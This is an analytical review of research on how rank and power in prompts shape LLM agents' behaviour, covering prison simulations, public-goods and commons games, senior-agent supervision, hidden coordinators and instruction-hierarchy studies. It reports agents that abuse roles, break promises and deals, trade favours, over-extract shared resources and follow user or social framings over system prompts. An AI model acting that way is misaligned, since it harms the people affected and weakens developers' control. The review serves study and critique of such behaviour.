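Each conversation had one guard, who sent ten messages, and one prisoner, who sent nine. The guard's goal was to keep control and prevent rebellion, and the prisoner's was to get either an extra hour in the yard or the guard's help in escaping. In some versions the guard had an abusive or respectful personality and the prisoner a rebellious or peaceful one, and in others neither was assigned a personality. Some prompts also included a warning that the conversation might turn toxic, or a statement that researchers were watching. With five open models, this made 200 scenarios, and the team ran each ten times,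 for 2,000 conversations.

Many of these conversations failed because an agent swapped roles or wrote its partner's lines. These failures occurred in 1.5% of conversations with Command-r, 13.25% with Llama 3, 37% with Orca 2, 72.75% with Mixtral and 90.5% with Mistral. The team dropped Mixtral and Mistral. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The table shows how the prisoners fared in the valid conversations. The last column is a calculation from the team's percentages.

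| Model | Won yard time | Won escape | Never tried to persuade the guard to allow escape | Escapes among those who tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% | 6 of 16 |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5.0% | 68.1% | 10 of 63 |
| Orca 2 | 23.0% | 6.5% | 47.9% | 8 of 64 |

Few prisoners escaped, mostly because few asked to be released. Of the 143 who asked, 24 (about one in six) persuaded the guard to let them go, which suggests a guard that is bad at its job rather than one that abuses its power.

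The team also used software to flag toxic, harassing and violent messages, and guards produced more of them than prisoners in almost every setting. The team estimated that switching from a respectful guard to an abusive one raised the share of toxic messages by about 38 percentage points, while switching from a peaceful prisoner to a rebellious one raised it by about 8. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference. Most of the guard's effect comes from the wording of the role, because the abusive guards had instructions to be "merciless" and not to hesitate to humiliate the prisoner.

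Some guards without a personality were hostile too. The estimates imply that at least about a tenth of the messages in these conversations were toxic, since a respectful guard with a peaceful prisoner produced about 10 percentage points fewer and no rate can fall below zero. Campedelli and colleagues conclude that the roles alone are enough to bring out anti-social behaviour. That may be true of the role of prison guard, but it doesn't follow for power in general. Even these guards had orders to prevent insubordination, and the study included no conversations between equals, such as two prisoners arguing over the exercise yard, who might have been just as rude.

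The team also suggests that a submissive prisoner may encourage abuse, but the experiment can't show this. It never paired a peaceful prisoner with a guard that had no assigned personality, so the prisoner's effect can't be separated from the guard's.

A more recent prison simulation, *Algorithmic Authority* (2026), reports very large effects of role in newer models. But it dates its answers from GPT-5.1 to early September 2025, and OpenAI did not release that model until November. Its figures are best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

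### A shared pot and a manager

A game can measure the use of power more exactly than a conversation can, because each decision has a numerical payoff. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a society of agents, adding one institution at a time: speech, mixed groups, a manager, a salary for the manager, secret punishment and elections.

The basic game has five players and lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

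(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 5.

Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, that player earns 45.6 and the others earn 25.6 each. A player gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

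The manager also plays, but can see what each person contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target three. Refusing to contribute gains a player at most 13.6 tokens, so the manager can cancel that gain by spending five tokens on punishment.

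Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of decisions when left alone, and in 100% once a manager could punish it. They attribute the increase to enforcement, which they say "rescues defectors". But the groups with a manager could also talk, while the groups at 16% could not. Comparing the managed groups with the study's groups that talked without a manager gives a very different result. In the table, all five players in a group run on the same model, and the figures are the share of decisions in which a player contributed anything.

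| Model | Silent, no manager (first experiment) | Silent, no manager (second experiment) | Talking, no manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% |

Talking alone raised Grok to 95%, so a manager could add at most 5 points. Qwen reached 62% by talking alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager, depending on how the manager got the job. In these groups, a manager's power added little to the effect of talking.

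The first two columns give reason to doubt all the study's smaller effects. They show the same condition in two experiments, yet Gemini's rate differs by 40 points and DeepSeek's by 33. The study doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The percentages also don't show how much the players gave. Claude's 100% in silence meant an average contribution of 10 tokens out of 20, and that average doubled when the players could speak publicly.

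Mixed groups, drawn from five of the six models, give better evidence that a manager helps, because all of these groups could talk. With an elected manager, 99% to 100% of decisions were contributions. Without one, the rate was between 80.5% and 90% in the five mixtures that included Qwen and 99.5% in the one that didn't. A manager seems to help when a group contains a persistent free-rider, although each mixture had only two trials without a manager. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents contributed well even without a manager.

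Experiments with people would suggest effects in the same direction. Seyedin and colleagues took the three-to-one punishment rate from a classic experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), in which cooperation among people held up when they could pay to punish each other. Other experiments have found that people contribute more when others do, as Qwen did. But no people played the version with a manager, so nobody knows whether the effects would be the same size in people. Fehr and Gächter's players also punished each other as equals, not as boss and subordinate.

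It isn't clear how often the managers punished anyone. When the team put one model in charge of four copies of another, the published table showed only zeros for punishments and rewards. The zeros for rewards can hardly be right, because contributions alone can raise a group's earnings by at most 0.6 × 100 × 20 = 1,200 tokens over the game, and groups in the same table gained up to 1,520. The extra tokens presumably came from rewards. If the zeros for punishment are correct, the threat of punishment was enough without the managers carrying it out.

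### Deals, promises and elections

Agents bargained privately more often when the manager received a salary of 5 extra tokens a round. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen agents offered each other deals, at rates of 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 turns. With the salary, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also offered some deals (7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 per 100 turns). GPT-4o agents offered none in either case.

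Seyedin and colleagues compare this to corruption, which is probably too harsh. In their leading example of a deal, a Claude agent asks for a vote and says that it would reward those who cooperate if elected. Human candidates make such promises in public. Nobody has checked the categories against human judgement. The prompt also told every agent to maximise its own earnings, which gave each one a reason to seek a paid job, so the prompt accounts for much of the apparent ambition.

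After the votes, agents kept only 18% of the deals that the team could trace to the end. A manager that wins office with a promise and then ignores it is abusing its position, but managers broke slightly fewer of these deals (33%) than voters did (39%).

Power had even less to do with whether agents kept their promises about contributions. Having a manager changed how much Qwen agents gave more than whether they kept their promises. The team counted a promise as broken when an agent's contribution differed from its public statement by more than 5 tokens or 25%. Qwen agents broke 33.5% of their promises when they could speak publicly and had no manager, and between 13% and 33% when they had one.

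Anonymous punishment may have made the other models slightly less honest. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents broke no promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises when the manager punished anonymously. Seyedin and colleagues treat this as evidence that honesty depends on accountability. However, the same condition in this study can give results 40 points apart, so changes this small mean little.

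The agents held an election every five rounds, in which the current manager could stand again, and they rarely replaced their manager. Groups running on a single model never did so in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Claude and Grok.

The team interprets this as entrenched leadership and concludes that change happens only in mixed groups. But if single-model groups replaced their managers at the same rate as mixed ones, 27 elections in a row without a change would still happen about one time in ten. Staying in office also isn't an abuse in itself. The candidates in a single-model group were copies of each other, and most groups were cooperating well, so the voters had little reason to switch. The worry would be justified if agents kept re-electing a manager that was visibly robbing them, but the study didn't test that.

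### When the rules let a leader take more

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave some agents an easier opportunity for abuse. The game follows a 2011 experiment in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker showed that unequal authority can change how well a group of people manages a shared resource. Four agents draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. An agent earns one point for each $3 it takes, and every agent earns one point for each $4 left in the pool. The remaining money then doubles, to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

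In one version, all four agents are equal. In another, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but can take at most $30, like everyone else. In a third, a "king" also moves last but can take everything. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
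| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A greedy king would earn more by taking less. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and the game ends, whereas a king who takes $15 earns 20 points and the pool refills, so he would earn 240 points over 12 rounds. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was available to them, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run. They hurt themselves as well as their subjects, which suggests bad judgement at least as much as abuse.

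The kings that kept the pool alive may be a better example of abuse. In the surviving runs that Borah shows, GPT-4o and o3 kings behaved as a shrewd and selfish person would. They took little until the final round, then took a large share when it could no longer cause a later shortage.

The institutions around agents can also affect how much they misuse power. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had agents play government bodies, such as a treasury and a parliament, under three constitutions that differed in how they concentrated and checked authority. An LLM judge checked the runs for abuse of authority or trading of favours. It flagged 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under a federal template, 10% under a communist one and none under a socialist one with more distributed oversight. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 41.7%, 75% and 30%.

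The two researchers argue that institutions matter more than the choice of model. But the worst constitution differs between the two models, and judging by the percentages, each combination was run only about ten times. The constitutions also differ in too many ways to tell which rule made the difference.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a fishing community could fine or expel members. How readily they sacrificed a fellow member depended on how scarce the fish were and on one sentence of framing in the prompt.

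### Seniors who have to read the work

In a common arrangement, several junior agents report to a senior one, which turns their reports into the final answer. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, perform the senior role in over 12,000 runs.

The team prepared all the juniors' material in advance so that it could change one feature and see whether the senior's decision changed. The tasks came from three real institutions. A conference chair had to weigh reviews of a research paper, a judge had to check lawyers' statements against the record, and the chair of a parliamentary committee had to report what witnesses said, including any caveats they gave. One version of the prompt gave only the role and the task, and the other also listed the role's duties.

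| Senior role | Failure | Role and task only | Duties listed | Best and worst model (role and task only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference chair | Follows a majority of vague reviews against the paper's real outcome | 48% | 28% | 20% and 71% |
| Judge | States a planted false fact as true | about 3% | about 3% | 0% and 7% |
| Committee chair | Cites a claim without either of the witness's two stated limits | 47% | 33% | 20% and 65% |

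Each of the 118 papers in the first row had three vague reviews that argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review that argued for it. A chair that follows the three may be counting votes, or it may have read the paper and agreed with them. To tell these apart, the team had the same models judge the papers without reviews, and they disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time. The reviews therefore account for about 17 of the 48 points in the first row. This difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

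Listing the duties in the prompt removed the excess altogether, but it also made chairs more willing to overrule a majority that was right. Their agreement with such majorities fell from 99% to 91%. If right and wrong majorities were equally common, the longer prompt would raise the chairs' agreement with the real decisions from 75.5% to 81.5%. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the drop from 48% to 28% in agreement with wrong majorities suggests.

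Adding a more senior chair hardly helped. After the first chair made a recommendation, the senior chair read the same paper and reviews and issued the final decision. With the shorter prompt, the senior chair agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases where the majority was wrong.

The judges did much better, perhaps because a false fact is easier to check than the quality of an argument. Their true error rate may be lower than 3%, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of 15 cases in which the scoring model flagged a judge for repeating the false fact. But the judges corrected the lawyer's mistake in only 9% of rulings with the shorter prompt and 25% with the longer one.

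The committee figures are the least reliable. Three people who labelled a sample of the reports put the failure rate between 14% and 85%, depending on how strictly they read the rule. The comparison between models is more reliable than the failure rate itself.

All of this is poor supervision, and none of the senior agents stood to gain from a bad decision. The team never asked an agent with no rank to summarize the same material, so seniority may not be the cause. Xie and colleagues also cite an August 2026 research note in which Anthropic reported that a "CEO hierarchy" prompt made little difference to agents developing games.

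### The right to send work back

Many systems let a manager return reports for revision by default. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether this improves the work. Teams made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote business reports on 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. For each laptop, one team's manager could return work up to twice, while another team's manager could only comment. The same models filled the same roles in both teams.

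Five LLM judges scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports from teams whose manager could not send work back averaged 4.72 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the other teams (p = .009). The difference in clarity was similar but less robust. Teams whose manager could send work back also used 51.5% more tokens, the small units of text that determine a model's running cost.

Agachan and colleagues traced the gap to the revisions, since the first drafts were alike in both kinds of team. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager never demanded a revision, the report was no worse than its counterpart.

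The finished reports contained 53% more of these cautious words, but that is only about five in a report of about 1,040 words, instead of three or four. Some of that caution may have been appropriate, since a report could rest on as few as five customer reviews. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred those from the team without the right of return in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance.

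The experiment therefore shows that supervision was costly and slightly unhelpful, with managers asking for changes that didn't improve the reports. It doesn't show that authority was to blame, because no colleague of equal rank demanded the same revisions in any team, and Wang's auditors often changed their estimates for colleagues too. The two managers' prompts also differed in more than the right to send work back, since one manager reviewed the team's whole record and the other only the latest piece of work.

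Agachan and colleagues recommend giving managers this right only when they can verify the work. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. Only the list of specifications in each report had checkable answers, and both kinds of team got almost all of those right, so managers had almost nothing to fix.

The same group cites a different result from a preregistered experiment by Zohrehvand and others, in which an AI manager that could only communicate improved the performance of human teams. So the problem may lie in how models revise their work rather than in having a model as the boss.

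### A coordinator the team can't see

Users and junior agents often don't know that a coordinating agent exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) examined the effects of this secrecy in teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some teams had a known leader, some had no leader, and others had a hidden coordinator whose edited summaries reached the team as anonymous policy updates. Agents could speak to the group, whisper to one member or write private notes that only the researcher saw.

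In the first task, an automated system in a shared building made increasingly coercive demands. It asked for sexual disclosures, for example, and finally ordered the group to choose someone to send into the freezing cold. The table shows how the agents behaved when their prompts also contained a long list of ethical principles.

| Role | Private notes as a share of actions | Words spoken to the group |
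|---|---|---|
| Known leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Members with a known leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden coordinator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Members with a hidden coordinator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Members with no leader | 6.1% | 1,336 |

Fukui, a psychiatrist, describes the hidden coordinators as "dissociated" and suggests that invisible power drives its holder into private monologue. The wording of the role is a simpler explanation for most of this result. The coordinator was told in its prompt that the members didn't know it existed and that its statements were "not directly visible" to them. An agent with those instructions has good reason to write notes rather than address the group.

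The main measure, Fukui's "dissociation index", has a similar problem, because a high score isn't clearly a bad sign. The index rises with private notes and with words about protecting people, and falls with sexual words. In this scenario, a group that refused the sexual demands and defended its members would score higher on the last two.

Ordinary members with a hidden coordinator wrote almost twice as many private notes as those with no leader, although their role prompts were identical. But the first group also received unexplained announcements that team policy had changed, and one of their four teammates was unusually quiet. Either could make an agent more guarded, even without a hidden coordinator.

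The title's claim that hidden coordinators suppress protective behaviour is also weaker than it sounds. Members used 30.7 protective words on average with no leader, 26.1 with a known leader and 24.0 with a hidden one, so about two-thirds of the drop occurred even when the leader was known.

In the second task, the teams reviewed a software plan with three planted flaws: a contradiction, a security hole and employee monitoring that was on by default. All 125 teams found at least one flaw, and nearly all found all three. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss damage inside a team, but the result is equally consistent with there being no damage. The task was too easy to show whether a hidden coordinator makes a team's work worse.

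## Why does a rank in the prompt change behaviour?

Rank may change behaviour in more than one way. A hidden coordinator is told in its prompt that nobody can see it, which gives it an obvious reason to write private notes. A senior GPT-5 agent says "we" more than its junior partner with no such reason in its prompt, which doesn't mention pronouns.

### Three explanations

Suppose that Lee, the warehouse employee, accepts Dana's date for the stock count without argument.

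The model may simply be continuing a pattern in human text. Its training data contains many exchanges in which employees agree with managers, so an agreeable reply is likely to follow a manager's proposal.

Alternatively, the model may treat the rank as an instruction. Post-training rewards models for following the instructions in a prompt, and a model can interpret "the manager you report to" as a request to do what that manager wants.

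The third possibility is that the model infers what kind of person Lee is, using rank as one clue among several, and writes what that person would say. "Warehouse employee" might suggest someone practical who wants to keep the job, and those traits would affect much more than how often Lee agrees.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Human patterns | Instruction | Character |
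|---|---|---|---|
| Give credentials without saying whose view counts | Some deference | Little or none | Some deference |
| Measure habits the prompt doesn't mention, such as pronouns | The human pattern | No effect | The human pattern, if it suits the character |
| Hold a long conversation | The effect shifts with the recent text | The effect lasts | The effect shifts if the character's conduct does |
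| Test the model before post-training | The effect is already there | Weak or absent | The effect is already there |

The columns for patterns and characters are almost the same, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests this is because learning to continue human text may lead a model to learn characters. People's traits, values and style stay fairly constant across their writing, so a model that infers them can more easily predict the rest of a person's text.

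### An improviser without a script

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out the character explanation for base models, which have had no post-training. Given a description of a speaker and the start of a dialogue, a base model continues the dialogue plausibly. If it has learned well from its training text, the speaker will respond as people would expect of someone who fits the description.

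They call this role-play, but warn against picturing an actor who has studied a part. The model doesn't commit to one character in advance. At any point, many characters fit the text so far, and each new line narrows or shifts the range, as in improvised theatre.

They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object gives answers that are consistent with each other, without having chosen an object, and finally names one that fits them all. If the player regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. By the same reasoning, Lee's prompt is compatible with many different employees. One run may produce a timid Lee and another a cheeky one, and a Lee who refuses Dana's first request will probably refuse later ones too.

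Nearly all the models in experiments on rank have had post-training, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to cover it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, the first stage of training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users normally meet. An agent with Lee's prompt might then be writing as Lee, or as the Assistant playing Lee. The second possibility would explain why Deng and Mihalcea's agents thanked each other for excellent points whatever their rank.

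Some evidence suggests that the characters a model plays correspond to patterns in its internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared this activity across many characters. It varied most along a direction running from the default Assistant to the other characters, and this held in several models. The same method could show whether managers and trainees also differ in a consistent direction.

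*R²A* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. If *x* is the task and the conversation so far, *p* the role prompt, *z* a character and *τ* what the model writes, then

P(*τ* | *x*, *p*) = ∫ *q*(*z* | *x*, *p*) P(*τ* | *x*, *z*) d*z*.

The term *q* covers selection, meaning which character the model settles on. The other term covers realisation, meaning how the model writes that character. The formula describes behaviour and doesn't require two separate parts inside the model. A simulated leader can therefore go wrong in two ways. Llama's leaders said "I" too often, perhaps because the model selected the wrong sort of leader, or because it selected the right sort but wrote their speech unconvincingly.

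The best evidence that models play characters comes from roles that change behaviour through a trait the prompt didn't ask for. When the partner in Wang's accounting study hinted at a promotion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost stopped changing its estimates. If Sonnet had treated the partner's rank as an instruction, it should have obeyed at least as readily after this reminder of the partner's power. An auditor who values independence would do the same as Sonnet, though the praise in the hint could also have caused the change.

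### A doctorate or an order

The main evidence that rank works as an instruction comes from *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. In its pilot, credentials alone produced a gap in deference of only 6 percentage points. In the full experiment, the prompts said whose judgement took precedence, and the gap was 35 points. Barkett argues that a doctorate and 18 years of experience are only information about a partner, while a sentence about whose judgement counts is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions.

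The thesis gives neither the pilot's sample size nor its prompts, but the p-value indicates how precise the estimate was. In an ordinary two-sided test, p = .23 puts the estimate about 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 5 points and the 95% interval ran from roughly −4 to 16. Credentials almost certainly had less effect than the explicit ranks, but their effect could still have been 10 or 15 points, which would be large enough to matter.

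The stronger wording also combined a role with an instruction. It used the title "junior trainee" and told the trainee to give the senior's judgement "significant weight". Neither experiment included a prompt with the titles alone, which would have separated the two, so the 35 points may partly come from the model's idea of how a trainee behaves.

The instruction explanation better fits how the senior agent behaved. Barkett describes the senior as told that its assessments carry the most weight, and GPT-4.1 nano mostly kept its assessments in that role.

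### The CEO, the intern and the system prompt

If models treat rank as an instruction about whom to follow, they should obey the ranking that AI companies teach them. OpenAI's rules for its models, for example, give a developer's message, such as a system prompt, precedence over a user's when the two conflict.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested this with pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing entirely in English and entirely in French. They combined six such pairs with 100 everyday writing tasks and put each instruction in a pair in the priority position in turn. A program could check which instruction the model had obeyed.

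When the system prompt gave one instruction and the user's message gave the opposite, six models followed only the system prompt's instruction in 10% to 46% of responses on average. They followed the same instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt helped some models, but the best result was 64%.

The team then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to different sources: a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. They measured

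priority adherence = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂),

where *R*₁ is the share of responses that obey only the higher-ranking instruction and *R*₂ the share that obey only the other. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
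| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every social framing outweighed the system prompt in all three models. Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb social hierarchies from human text in pre-training, and that these hierarchies can influence models more than the artificial ranking of system over user that they learn later.

The CEO's own influence was much weaker, however. Each instruction came from the CEO as often as from the intern, so a model that ignored job titles would score 50%. Only GPT-4o mini clearly favoured the CEO. Qwen scored just 4 points above 50%, and Claude scored well below it, siding with the intern about twice as often as with the CEO. Geng and colleagues don't discuss this reversal.

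The majority was the only source that all three models favoured, and a majority isn't a rank. Its influence resembles that of the teammates in Vaid's cheating experiments, who had no authority over each other.

The low scores for the system prompt aren't simply evidence of weak authority either. Qwen's score of 14.4% means it obeyed the user in about six out of seven counted cases. But the user's instruction always came later, which may have given the user an advantage, whereas the team balanced the order of the CEO's and intern's instructions. Repeating the task in the system prompt didn't help most models, so the user's advantage doesn't come only from having the task and the instruction in the same message.

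GPT-4o mini complicates the claim about pre-training. It had the highest score in every column, and OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source. That training may have made it more responsive to ranks of all kinds, including the CEO's. Three models are too few to tell, and the team didn't test any model before its post-training.

### Inside the model

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for these conflicts in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 120,000 prompts. Zeng trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity to predict, before the model had written a word, which instruction it would obey. The probes worked well from the early layers onwards.

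Each probe finds a direction in the model's internal activity that correlates with obeying the higher-ranking source. The directions for the CEO, *Nature* and the majority were similar to each other, but the direction for the system prompt was almost unrelated to them. This is evidence against a single internal rule to follow whoever ranks higher. However, the system prompt also appears in a different place in the text from the CEO's sentence, so the probes may partly have detected that difference in position.

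Zeng also estimated how much each instruction's words contributed to the first word of the answer. The higher-ranking instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71.0% of prompts about a majority and a minority, but in only 6.5% of those with a system prompt and a user message. The majority prompts were the only ones about social rank in this analysis, so the 71.0% isn't direct evidence about bosses.

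In a last test, Zeng asked the model "What is the capital of China?" and had the system prompt require fewer than 5 words and the user message more than 30, or the other way round. While the model answered, Zeng added the average difference in activity between majority prompts and system prompts. If the majority's influence could be transferred this way, the model should have followed the system prompt more. Instead, its answers became shorter in both versions. Zeng takes this as a sign that the change strengthened instruction-following regardless of who gave the instruction. A change that merely made answers shorter would have produced the same result.

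*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes V-Steer, a method for changing which of two conflicting instructions a language model follows. It works on attention heads, small components of the model that carry information from earlier words to the next one. V-Steer finds the heads in which the unwanted instruction contributes more than the wanted one, then multiplies the wanted instruction's signal in those heads by 3.5 and the unwanted one's by 0.25. In three models, obedience to the system prompt rose from under 18% to between 70% and 92%.

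The team also used the method to counter the effect of rank, strengthening the intern's instruction and weakening the CEO's. The table shows how often models obeyed the CEO.

| Model | Short prompts: before | Short prompts: after | Long prompts: before | Long prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 14.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.2% | 7.8% | 33.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5% | 15.9% | 60.8% | 18.2% |

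The starting rates are shares of all responses, including those that obeyed neither instruction, so most of them don't show the strong tendency to follow the socially favoured source that Zeng and colleagues describe. A model that obeyed the CEO 42% of the time may have obeyed the intern just as often. The exceptions are the two Llama models with long prompts, which obeyed the CEO more than half the time and so must have obeyed the intern less often. The larger one's rate was 60.8%, but the smaller one's was only 50.6%, so it may have favoured the CEO by very little.

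V-Steer shows that rank can be overridden inside a model, but it doesn't explain why the CEO had any influence in the first place. The researchers choose which words the method strengthens, and it strengthened the higher-ranking source in the first test and the lower-ranking one in the second.

### What fifteen turns do to rank

Vijjini and colleagues measured how rank affected their job pairs after 5, 10 and 15 turns, and concluded that most of the effects fade. Shanahan and colleagues' account would lead us to expect this, since a brief description matters less as the conversation adds to it or overwrites it. An instruction in the system prompt, however, is still there at turn 15.

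The effect fades only slightly, though. Senior agents' advantage in persuasion fell from 5.9 to 5.1 percentage points with Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 2.9 to 2.8 with GPT-5. The rank gap in harmful compliance hardly changed in any of the three models in the main comparison. Rates of persuasion and compliance fell a little for both ranks.

The pronoun gaps between GPT-5's senior and junior agents changed more, but in opposite directions. Senior agents said "I" less than juniors by 0.52 points after 5 turns and by 0.40 after 15, while the gap in "we" grew from 0.46 to 0.55. These figures are probably running averages, because the Llama models' final figures match those for their whole conversations. If so, and if each third of the conversation was about equally long, the gap in the last five turns alone was 0.28 for "I" and 0.65 for "we".

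A general weakening of the role could not produce both changes. Senior agents may speak more and more for the pair as the joint task takes shape. That would fit a character whose conduct develops, or a pattern in how human meetings progress, but it is hard to see what instruction would produce it.

### Asking a model to ignore rank

If a rank works as an instruction, another instruction should be able to cancel it. The requests to avoid authority bias and harmful compliance, mentioned earlier, were part of a larger test in which Vijjini and colleagues asked for a high degree of each effect, a low degree or none. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which an agent gave way to a junior or senior partner.

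| Model and request | Persuaded by junior | Persuaded by senior | Complied with junior | Complied with senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no request | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5, high | 15.5 | 18.0 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, low | 5.4 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, none | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 15.8 | 20.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
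| Qwen 2.5 7B, no request | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 19.4 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

GPT-5 responded far more than the small open models. The table shows that the open models' rates fell by roughly a quarter, although Vijjini and colleagues say these models stayed within 1–2% of their usual rates.

When the prompt asked for no authority bias, the agents yielded less to everyone, but seniors kept nearly the same relative advantage. Senior agents persuaded Llama 1.30 times as often as juniors did without the request and 1.31 times as often with it. For Qwen, the ratio went from 1.24 to 1.23, and for GPT-5 from 1.16 to 1.13.

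Asking the models for a high degree of authority bias didn't increase it either. Safety training might explain why GPT-5 wouldn't become more willing to write harmful text on request, but being persuaded by a boss's case for space exploration isn't unsafe. If the models were already treating rank as an instruction, explicitly asking them to give it more weight should have had some effect.

The pronoun effect was even harder to remove. When the prompt asked for no pronoun effect, GPT-5's gap between ranks in the use of "we" was 0.69 points, larger than the 0.56 without the request. Agents of both ranks used "I" much less with the request, but senior agents cut back more, so they said "I" 52% less often than juniors, compared with 33% less often without it.

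The request was poorly worded. It defined the effect as a "statistically significant difference" between two speakers' pronouns, without saying which pronouns or which speaker should use them more. No agent could check that during a conversation. But Deng and Mihalcea plainly asked their leaders to say "we" more, and that failed too, so unclear wording is probably not the whole problem.

### Bigger models and later training

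Vijjini and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and the larger model showed a smaller rank gap in all three.

| Family | Persuasion gap: smaller model | Persuasion gap: larger model | Compliance gap: smaller model | Compliance gap: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B and 24B) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
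| Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Llama's drop in persuasion may not be real, since the figures for the larger model conflict, as mentioned earlier. If the overall trend holds, none of the three explanations predicts it. Larger models generally predict human text better and follow instructions better, and either ability should have made the effects of rank stronger. Something else may weaken these effects in larger models, such as being better at judging whether an argument or request is any good. The pronoun effect did not vary consistently with model size.

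The last comparison was between two methods of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The gap in persuasion was 3.4 points in a Mistral model after SFT and 3.8 in one after DPO. In the OLMo 32B model, it was 2.7 after SFT and 2.9 after DPO. The compliance gaps also changed little, and Vijjini and colleagues conclude that both effects come mainly from pre-training and the conversation itself.

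That doesn't follow, because SFT and DPO are both post-training methods. A DPO model has normally been through SFT first, so the comparison shows only what DPO added. SFT could have created the whole effect without DPO changing it.

DPO may have changed how rank affects pronoun use. After SFT, senior OLMo agents said "I" slightly more than juniors and "we" slightly less, the reverse of the human pattern. After DPO, both differences reversed to match the human pattern, though only the difference in "I" was statistically significant.

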